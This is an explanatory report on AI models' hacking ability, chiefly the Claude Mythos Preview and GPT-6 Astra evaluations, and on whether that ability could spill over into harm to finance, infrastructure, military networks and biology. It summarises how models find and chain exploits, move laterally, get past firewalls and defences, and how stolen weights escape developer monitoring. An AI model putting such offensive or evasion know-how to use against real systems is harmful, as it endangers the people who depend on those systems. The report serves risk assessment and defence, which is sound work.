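# Can AI Hacking Ability Spread Harm to Finance, Infrastructure, Military Networks and Biology?

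## How software is exploited, and why AI raised the alarm in 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write programs can also find security flaws in them and use those flaws to break in. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at this that the company held it back from general release. Within a week the US Treasury and central banks in three countries had reacted. Officials, executives and commentators have since argued that the danger extends well beyond stolen data to the financial system, critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, and national defence, and that dangers from biology may come next. Many steps lie between a flaw in a program and harm of these kinds.

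### From a flaw to a break-in

Every large program contains mistakes, most of them harmless. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Many vulnerabilities are errors in how a program handles memory. For example, a program may set aside room for a short piece of data, fail to check the length of what arrives, and let the excess overwrite something else. Others are errors of logic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own security researchers, mentions login systems that admitted people who did not know the password.

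Suppose an intruder wants to stop deliveries at a freight company. The company has a public website, an office network behind it, and a warehouse where computers drive the conveyor belts. The intruder first learns which of the company's machines accept connections from the internet and what software they run, then looks for a flaw in that software. The most valuable flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair exists yet. An old flaw may work just as well. Software makers publish repairs, or patches, but customers can take months to install them, and anyone who studies a patch closely can see where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to these older flaws.

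An intruder who knows of a flaw still needs an *exploit*, which is code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of it. Modern operating systems make exploits hard to write. For instance, they shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker who can overwrite a location cannot tell what is stored there. Attackers often respond by chaining flaws together, using one to reveal the layout and another to overwrite the memory.

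A working exploit lets the intruder run commands on the company's web server. This initial access is called a foothold, and a stolen password or a deceptive email can also provide one without an exploit. The web server's software usually has permission to do little more than serve pages, so the intruder looks for a second flaw, or a careless setting, that gives them an administrator's privileges. Even then the server may hold nothing valuable, but other machines are set up to trust it and passwords pass through it. The intruder uses that trust and those passwords to log in to an office computer, and from there to another. Going from one compromised computer to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. On each computer, the intruder again looks around, collects passwords, raises privileges and moves on.

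In the last stage of an attack, the intruder carries out the objective. ATT&CK, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' actions by purpose. It separates stealing data from "impact", which means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems. The freight company's intruder might copy customer records, scramble the dispatch database, or try to reach the computers that drive the conveyors. Two of the catalogue's fifteen purposes, hiding and disabling the defenders' tools, can matter at any stage.

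All this is slow work for people. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across several machines, which take human experts many hours, days or weeks. Such experts are scarce, which gave some protection. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of Mythos Preview, that many flaws lasted a long time because few people had the skill to find and exploit them.

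### How an AI agent does the work

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program on its own. An *agent* is a language model connected to ordinary software that can do these things for it. The software gives the model a task, and the model replies with a command. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model works from, and the model then writes another command. If a command fails, the model can use the error message in its next attempt. The loop continues until the model reports a result or the budget runs out.

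Carlini and colleagues used a simple version of this loop. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. In a typical attempt, the model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test each suspicion, and added diagnostic code where it needed more information. It then either stated that it had found nothing or wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.

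The researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 to set the order of the search. Files that take in raw data from the internet or check users' identities came first, and files that only define a few constants came last. Many copies of the model then worked at once, each on a different file, so that they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy reviewed their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

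This trial and error works because a computer can check many of the answers. Standard testing tools detect memory errors reliably, and when the researchers sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, all of them proved genuine. Logic errors can't be checked as reliably. Most attempts also find little of value. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost just under $20,000 and found one critical flaw, which was 27 years old, and several dozen lesser problems. The run that found the critical flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

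Anthropic's researchers say they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. They report that its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, and that the same improvements made it better at fixing flaws.

### Why defenders want the same tool

Defenders search for flaws too, and a company that finds one in its own product can fix it before an intruder exploits it. A working exploit also helps defenders decide which of many suspected flaws to deal with first. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that they might have dismissed as harmless after reading the code, but the attempt to exploit it showed that the usual protections did not apply.

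Carlini and colleagues also point to the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers, and they did. Today the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, routinely use fuzzers to protect their work. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course and favour defenders in the end, though they allow that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

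An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, and get everyone to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company's greatest concern in internal testing had been the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws.

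### Two kinds of computer, four domains

The freight company's web server, office machines and dispatch database are *information technology* (IT), computers that handle data. The machines that run its conveyors are *operational technology* (OT), computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and breakers.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how OT differs from office computing. An office server can usually restart in the middle of the day, but a controller in a chemical plant often cannot, so its owners must plan an outage days or weeks ahead to patch it. Office computers last three to five years, while OT commonly lasts ten to fifteen and can exceed twenty, and some of it depends on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Information security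 programmes typically put the confidentiality of data first, whereas plants put human safety first and keeping the process running second. OT was once separate from other networks and used specialised equipment, but it has lost much of that isolation as its owners have connected it to business systems and adopted standard computers and operating systems.

Financial institutions depend mainly on IT. Their computers keep the record of who owns what, move payments between banks, and match buyers with sellers. When these computers fail, wages go unpaid, shops cannot take cards, and depositors who doubt a bank's records may all try to withdraw their money at once. A particular concern is that many institutions could fail together. The International Monetary Fund has warned that vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure could quickly multiply across institutions, according to *What Claude Mythos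 means for financial services firms’ operational resilience*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters.

The US government counts sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Besides dams and power stations, they cover food, hospitals, emergency services, financial services and the defence industry, so the domains in this report overlap. All sixteen sectors use OT. Control rooms use it to oversee the distribution of electricity, water, oil and gas from a distance, and its failure can injure or kill people, wreck equipment, or release hazardous material. NIST also warns that an incident in one sector can spread to others that depend on it.

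Armed forces use computers for payroll, spare parts, intelligence, communications and weapons control. A break-in can expose plans, delay orders, or leave commanders unsure whether the information on their screens is accurate, and losing even a routine supply system can ground aircraft. Militaries also rely on civilian power and transport. Anthropic's announcement mentions attacks by states that threatened infrastructure needed for both civilian life and military readiness.

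Biological laboratories store genetic sequences, experimental records and sample inventories on ordinary IT, and computers run many of their instruments. Their ventilation and door locks count as OT under NIST's definition, which includes building automation and physical access control. A failure could corrupt results, spoil samples that took years to collect, or in the worst case weaken the barriers around dangerous organisms. A separate and graver fear about AI and biology is that someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon.

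### The alarm of April 2026

For at least a decade, people had anticipated machines that could hack. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked and repaired software without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute began tracking the hacking skill of AI models in 2023, and even in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. At the end of 2025 the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced models had for the first time discovered large numbers of zero-days. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein treats that remark as a warning of what came next.

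On 7 April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting them. One had been in a widely used video library for sixteen years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could start fixing the flaws. It warned that banking, medical records, logistics and power grids all run on flawed software, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once other developers had similar models.

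Officials responsible for banks were the first to react visibly. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several of the largest US banks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were preparing their defences. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) gives much the same account, based on two of Reuters' own sources. Regulators class every bank at the meeting as important to the stability of the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada held a similar discussion with lenders three days later.

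Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 14 April that central banks and regulators had to quickly understand the implications of Anthropic's new model. The events in the Gulf might have seemed the latest challenge until the news from Anthropic arrived, he said in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). However, Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that an industry group that the Bank had convened met on 22 April and declared the sector "prepared". On 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that current models already exceed a skilled human practitioner in cyber capability, and work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost, according to the summary in CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The FCA's text advises firms to consider automated defences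 that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that models like Mythos make it much easier for non-state groups to take down critical infrastructure. He said power plants and water systems often go years without updates because their parts must keep working together and a change could set off further failures.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview was proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence, with the potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that "biological risks may soon follow". The essay opens by describing AI models improving in many fields at once, including biology, physics and code, and it presents biology as the next danger in a series. It does not describe hacking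 as a route to biological harm. In a footnote, Amodei suggested that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and a catastrophe could be far worse.

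## Three meanings of spillover and what each must assume

The dangers Amodei lists run from banks and power grids to biology, but they would arise in different ways. Someone could stop a bank's payments by exploiting its software, or use an AI model to plan a biological weapon without exploiting any software. People who say that hacking ability will spill over into other fields may therefore mean any of three things, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

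*Direct transfer* is the claim that skill at exploiting ordinary software also works against the software of a high-stakes domain. Goldstein makes the broadest version of this claim, that the ability to find zero-days could be used to sabotage banks, airports, hospitals, energy supplies and communications. In a clear case, an attacker exploits a flaw in a common operating system that also runs a bank's payment servers, and payments stop. In a borderline case, an attacker locks a water company's office computers while the pumps keep running. The company is part of critical infrastructure, but the attacker has only beaten the sort of software that any company has, so the attack doesn't show whether the water supply itself can be hacked.

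*Access through break-in* is the claim that hacking yields data, tools or equipment that then enable another kind of harm. The theft of an AI model is a clear case. A thief who copied the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, could run it without the developer's monitoring and use it for work the developer would have blocked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's weights much more tempting to steal. An attack on DNA order screening is a borderline case. Companies that make DNA check orders for hazardous sequences, and an intruder who disabled those checks would be exploiting a biology company's software, which looks like direct transfer. But nobody would come to harm until someone obtained the material and did difficult laboratory work with it, so the case fits better under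 access through break-in.

*Correlated capability* is the claim that the general progress which makes a model better at hacking also makes it better at other dangerous work, such as biology, without any break-in. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from a biosecurity organisation, argues from the relationship between models' cyber and biological abilities that "the same story will unfold in biology". A clear case would be a new model whose improved reasoning helps it both write better exploits and give better advice on failed experiments. Writing code to operate laboratory machines, one of the abilities in SecureBio's index of biological capability, is a borderline case. Programming is itself part of this biological work, so the two abilities overlap as well as having a common cause.

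### Why the evidence does not carry over

If a company trained a model only on hacking and the model broke into a power station's controls, that would be strong evidence for direct transfer but no evidence about biology. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the breadth of a system's capabilities from their depth, and give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of depth in a narrow field. The hacking model would also have depth in a narrow field, so its success would not support correlated capability, which is a claim about breadth.

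The other substitutions fail too. An intruder who steals research files from a laboratory may be unable to use them. If test scores in hacking and biology rose together, we would still not know whether an attacker can reach a turbine.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) encountered this separation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which compares the levels of dangerous capability at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. For hacking, they could propose a common minimum based on a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which researchers can measure attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack of this kind in six of ten attempts. For biology, they could not set a working minimum because they found no test that covers the whole path to harm, is still hard for the best models, and has been validated by outsiders. The cyber range result could not substitute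 for such a test.

The claims also imply different remedies. Repairing every software flaw would end direct transfer but leave correlated capability unchanged. Making a model refuse all dangerous questions about biology would not protect a bank.

### Direct transfer in five premises

For hacking skill to cause serious harm in a high-stakes domain by direct transfer, five things have to be true together.

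The skill has to be general. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of better coding and reasoning, which gives some reason to expect this. But hacking is more than one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against conflating finding flaws with developing exploits. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a less certain lead in finding flaws. The premise would be false if models outperformed experts on browsers and common operating systems but failed on unfamiliar banking or industrial software, given the same access and time.

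The domain also has to run on software that this skill can exploit. Anthropic asserted this of several domains at once in its announcement, but it can be true of one part of a domain and false of another. A bank's website might contain well-known flaws while its ledger runs on a program that no outsider has seen. To refute the premise for a particular harm, someone would have to show that the functions behind that harm contain no flaw the model can exploit, or that they don't depend on software at all, as with a valve that opens mechanically under pressure.

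A flaw is useful only to an attacker who can reach it. Showing that a system has no internet connection would not be enough to refute the premise that attackers can reach it, because they might come in through a supplier, an engineer's laptop or a stolen password. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, treats the routes into a system separately from the attacker's capability. These routes include the data, AI models and updates that operators take from outside. A convincing refutation would also test the indirect routes and find them closed.

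Control of the software must then be enough to cause serious harm. Researchers can test this premise without any hacking by giving a team full control of a replica system and seeing how much damage the team can do. If safety devices, spare equipment or staff who check the instruments keep the damage small, the premise fails for that system, however good AI models become at breaking in.

Finally, defenders must fail to stop or reverse the harm in time. How long they have depends on the target, since a freight company can survive a day without computers but an intensive care ward may not have an hour. Evidence against this premise would come from incidents and unannounced exercises in which staff caught intruders early, or restored service before anyone suffered serious loss. Such evidence can go out of date. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security,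 Withers (2025) expects that future AI systems could conduct whole attacks at machine speed, which would leave people less time to respond.

When a cyberattack does less harm than expected, it can be hard to tell which premise failed. Many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive to play a decisive part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but cyberattacks played a relatively modest one. Withers blames the labour involved. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so they are difficult to coordinate with a military campaign. If he is right, AI could remove that obstacle. But the modest outcome also fits two other explanations. Perhaps control of Ukrainian computers did little lasting damage, or perhaps the defenders restored their systems quickly. In either case, better hacking would change much less.

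### What the other two claims must add

Access through break-in also requires a general skill, exploitable software and a way in, here at the organisation that holds what the attacker wants. Controlling that organisation's computers need not cause harm in itself, but they must lead to something the attacker needs and could not get more easily elsewhere, so a stolen file that repeats published papers would not help. The attacker must also be able to recognise and understand what is valuable, and have the people, equipment and materials for the rest of the work.

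Researchers could test much of this by giving one group the kind of material a thief might take and another group only public sources, then setting both a harmless version of the task. If the first group did no better, the claim would fail for that material. Recovery gives less protection here than it does against direct transfer because, although a company can cancel a stolen password, restoring from a backup does not remove the thief's copy of a file.

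Correlated capability doesn't depend on any of the premises about software, but it has four of its own. The first is that the gain in hacking came from general progress, as in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If a developer had instead trained the model specifically on hacking, there would be little reason to expect a matching gain in other fields.

For the claim to hold, the same progress must also make models better at the parts of biology that matter to an attacker. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, objecting that Mythos is "not even better at biology than the last model". Thezvi replies that a model can be a real advance without scoring higher on every test. Both could be right, since one flat result between two models doesn't settle a trend. Several generations that improved greatly at hacking and hardly at all at biology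 would be much stronger evidence against the claim. Rising scores in both wouldn't prove it, because any two scores that rise with each generation will correlate, even if developers improved them by separate means.

Better test scores must then come with *uplift*, meaning that a person achieves more with the model than with other available means, such as textbooks and search engines. The person must also be able to complete the steps that the model can't do for them. SecureBio accepts that the comparison with hacking is weaker here. A model can find a flaw, write the exploit and run it on a computer, whereas biological harm requires someone to acquire materials and work under the constraints of a laboratory. Comparative trials would refute the claim of uplift if people with the model did no better than people without it.

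Estimates of these later steps are also harder to check than those for hacking. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers can use breach reports and cyber ranges to correct a wrong estimate about hacking, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to judge how hypothetical attackers would fare. They also expect the physical barriers to weaken as laboratories automate, so they regard this protection as temporary.

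### One attempt as a chain of steps

All three claims describe chains in which every step must succeed. The estimated probability of a whole chain is the product of the estimated probabilities of its steps, each assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to model nine types of cyberattack.

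Take the freight company from the previous section, with invented numbers. An attacker wants to stop its deliveries for a week by disabling the conveyor belts. The chance of reaching the company's office network is 0.1. From there, the chance of crossing to the computers that control the conveyors is 0.2. The chance of then causing a harmful effect, a stoppage in this case, is 0.05, and the chance of defeating the company's efforts to recover within the week is 0.5. The attempt as a whole succeeds with probability

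0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000.

If an AI model raises the attacker's chance of getting into office networks from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, the product becomes 0.0045, or about one in 220. The risk is nine times as high but still less than half of one percent. Even if the attacker becomes perfect at both entering networks and moving between them, the product is 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the remaining steps cap the chance of success at one in 40. A large gain in a hacking test may therefore bring only a small gain in the probability of serious harm.

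The cap holds only while the later steps stay hard. If the attacker also learned enough about conveyors from the model to raise the 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of success would rise from 0.0045 to 0.045. The cap also disappears if the attacker can bypass those steps. An attacker who scrambled the dispatch database might stop deliveries without touching a conveyor.

When an attacker has several ways to complete a step, only one needs to work. If the attacker has a 0.8 chance of exploiting a flaw and an independent 0.5 chance of stealing a password, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance of entry is 0.9. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about biology, where treating a stage with several possible routes as a single obstacle understates the risk.

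Real estimates of this kind depend heavily on their inputs. In one illustration, Anterola and colleagues multiplied step probabilities from a model of ransomware (an attack that locks data and demands payment) and got about 0.084, which they regard as a placeholder. When they varied only two of the steps within plausible limits, the result ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12.

### Many attempts

An attacker who fails at one freight company can try another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the invented example this gives:

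| Attacker's ability | Chance in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05% | about 5% |
| Reaches the network nine times in ten | 0.45% | about 36% |
| Perfect at the first two steps | 2.5% | about 92% |

A chance that is negligible for one attempt can be substantial over 100. More attempts can also substitute for more skill. If AI left the original attacker no better at any step but lowered the cost of each attempt enough to allow 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one success would be about 39%, slightly higher than the improved attacker's chance over 100 attempts.

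Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that AI hacking is dangerous mainly because it makes attacks less expensive in this way, at the stages that used to need scarce experts and a lot of time. They propose measuring how well a model can repeat a task across many targets, as well as whether it can do the task at all. Repetition is easier in some settings than in others. Anthropic's researchers could search their own copy of OpenBSD a thousand times without alerting anyone, but a thousand attempts on live companies would give defenders many chances to notice.

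An attacker has to get through every step of a single attempt, so the defender has to stop only one. Withers repeats the common saying that defenders must protect everything while attackers need only succeed once, which is true of attempts across many targets.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if the targets share a flaw. Suppose all 100 freight companies use the same conveyor controller, and the 0.05 expresses doubt about whether a particular method works on it. The method then works at every company or at none. There is a 5% chance that it works, in which case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, and about nine companies are stopped. Otherwise every attempt fails. The chance of at least one success therefore drops from 36% to about 5%, while the average number of successes remains 0.45. Harm becomes rarer but more concentrated,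 and stopping nine companies in the same week may do far more damage than stopping nine over several years, because customers have fewer alternatives. Thapa and colleagues describe this pattern in critical infrastructure, where the compromise of one shared AI supplier can expose many otherwise independent organisations.

Attempts also stop being independent when people learn from them. If the improved attacker learned enough from fifty failures to raise the probability of the conveyor step from 0.05 to 0.2 for the next fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success across all hundred would be about 68% instead of 36%. If defenders learned first, with one company detecting the method at the twentieth attempt and the others closing the flaw before the twenty-first, the chance would be about 9%. The outcome could therefore depend more on which side learns faster than on the starting probability.

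A full estimate of risk multiplies the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage each success does. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change these quantities in one ransomware scenario, the experts differed far more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chance of success at each step, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. This disagreement means that the effect of repeated attempts rests on some of the weakest estimates. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)*, suggests reviewing the assumptions of a model of this kind if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no effect.

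## Does hacking skill carry over to unfamiliar systems?

Direct transfer depends first on hacking skill being general, so that a model able to break a web browser could also break payment software or a factory network it has never seen. Most published tests use browsers, operating systems and simulated office networks, which AI models know well. These tests still give some idea of how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar systems. Since November 2025, AI agents have also broken into real organisations.

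### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. If so, the model's hacking skill is more likely to carry over to unfamiliar systems. A model trained specifically on browser flaws might be good only at hacking browsers. But if a model hacks well because it can read code closely, guess where the mistake is and test the guess, it should be able to do the same with any program it can read and run.

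The improvement was sudden. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning, so the skill evidently came from the model.

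However, outsiders cannot check how Anthropic trained the model, and a model can get a lot of practice at hacking without anyone intending it. The public text that teaches a model to program probably includes thousands of descriptions of old flaws and exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on zero-days partly to rule out recall of such descriptions, but OpenBSD and the other programs they name are still well known and have public code. The team also focused on memory errors, partly because it had long experience with them.

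Tests that cover several kinds of software are better evidence of breadth. Cheng and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, which contains 898 repaired flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, the engine of the Chrome browser, and many open-source programs. With two hours for each task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in all three groups. It also exploited all twelve smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency) in a set whose flaws were revealed only after its training data ended. The core of an operating system and a smart contract have little in common, so success at both suggests a fairly general skill.

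ExploitGym's conditions made the task easier, though. The models received the source code and a description of each flaw, and the testers had switched off several standard protections. In a separate set of 41 browser-engine flaws, tested with an important protection left on, Mythos Preview still exploited 21 to run code of its choosing.

The skill is also uneven. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in the type of program that cloud providers use to keep customers apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. If so, an attacker who got a copy of software that few people have audited, such as a bank's in-house ledger, might find flaws in it more easily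 than in curl.

### Isolated tasks and the time horizon

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell models, so its tests are a useful check on developers' claims. Its shorter tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

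AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents results like these as a *time horizon*, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well.

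AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software engineering data gathered by METR, a research non-profit. The similar rates are only weak evidence that hacking skill grows out of general programming skill, because developers could get the same result by training for each skill separately.

The horizons understate what the models can do in one respect, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit lets AISI compare old models with new ones, but attackers with enough money can exceed it. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 50 million tokens on 71 hacking exercises and found that larger budgets raised scores substantially. Across several fields, newer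 models also tended to reach higher scores when the budget was large, so a fixed limit may hide more of what each new generation can do.

In other respects the horizons are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take twelve, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its limit is unknown, and a larger set of long tasks might include some that are much harder for models. AISI also says that each horizon applies only to tasks that resemble those in its own collection, so nobody can use the horizons to predict how a model would do on an industrial controller or a private payment system.

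### A whole network with nobody guarding it

Isolated exercises do not show whether a model can sustain a long attack. AISI built "The Last Ones", the cyber range with the 32-step attack mentioned earlier, to test this. The attack starts with reconnaissance of a company network and ends with full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for operational technology. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

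In a long chain of steps, a small difference in reliability at each step has a large effect on how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. But each result comes from only ten attempts, so some of the apparent doubling could be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65% for the April result and about 26% to 88% for the May result.

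A more serious objection is that the range was undefended. The model started with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and the range had none of the defensive software that companies often install. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

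The absence of defenders in AISI's test could matter a great deal. If a company had, hypothetically, a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, even a model that never failed a step would get through less than one time in five (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). A quieter or shorter route would improve its chances, but nothing in AISI's test required the models to find one.

### Adding defences

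*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes hacking tests that added obstacles in stages, using models available by the end of January 2026. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.59 out of 1 on a single machine that it knew to be vulnerable, 0.37 in networks where it had to pick out the vulnerable machines, usually from among harmless ones, and 0.13 where it had to go through one machine to reach the next. Many models got stuck investigating harmless machines. None finished the longest chain, and the researchers concluded that attacks of this kind were beyond current AI. Mythos Preview's success on "The Last Ones" about two months later made that conclusion outdated, though it was on a different range.

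In three of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a web application firewall protected a website by blocking requests that resembled known attacks. They write that no model got past the firewall in any of the three, but their results table shows three models succeeding on one. Either way, the firewalls stopped most attempts. By June, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab had reported in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) that leading models could sometimes alter their malicious code until it got past a machine's defences.

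*Synthetic APTs* (2026) tests AI attackers against an AI defender that reads the network's logs, blocks addresses, locks accounts and isolates services. Unlike a filter, this defender reacts to an intruder as a security team would. An attack counts as successful only if it takes control of the whole domain or spreads to at least three machines. The paper also measures how long the defender takes to notice the attack, which is impossible on an undefended range.

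AISI has run several leading models against a test copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found flaws worth repairing. These flaws may fall far short of a full break-in, but the models found them in working software rather than in a purpose-built puzzle.

The most detailed evidence about real products comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular, a private company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. The evaluation's largest test sets objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planted flaws or a known route to success. Astra achieved 86 of 226 objectives, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It found new flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser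 and an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw allowed anyone who could reach the server over the network to run commands on it. Most software in the high-stakes domains is more obscure than these products, but the test covered a wide range of products, and Astra had to work out its own attacks.

However, Astra achieved none of the objectives in Irregular's hardest category, and Irregular found that Astra's ability did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the browser exploit, for example, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage if one part of the browser fails. An attacker would need another flaw to take over a browser in normal use.

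In Irregular's smaller tests, hacking skill improved unevenly from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but the score for evasion, which includes getting past defences, rose only from 51% to 52%. There were only 22 exercises in all, so these figures are rough. If they hold up, general progress has done little for the skill that an intruder needs most against an alert defender. Human judgement about what a model will find difficult is also unreliable. In the test on real products, Astra achieved 39% of the objectives that Irregular had rated hard and only 30% of those it had rated medium. Experts may therefore misjudge whether a model can break into an unfamiliar system.

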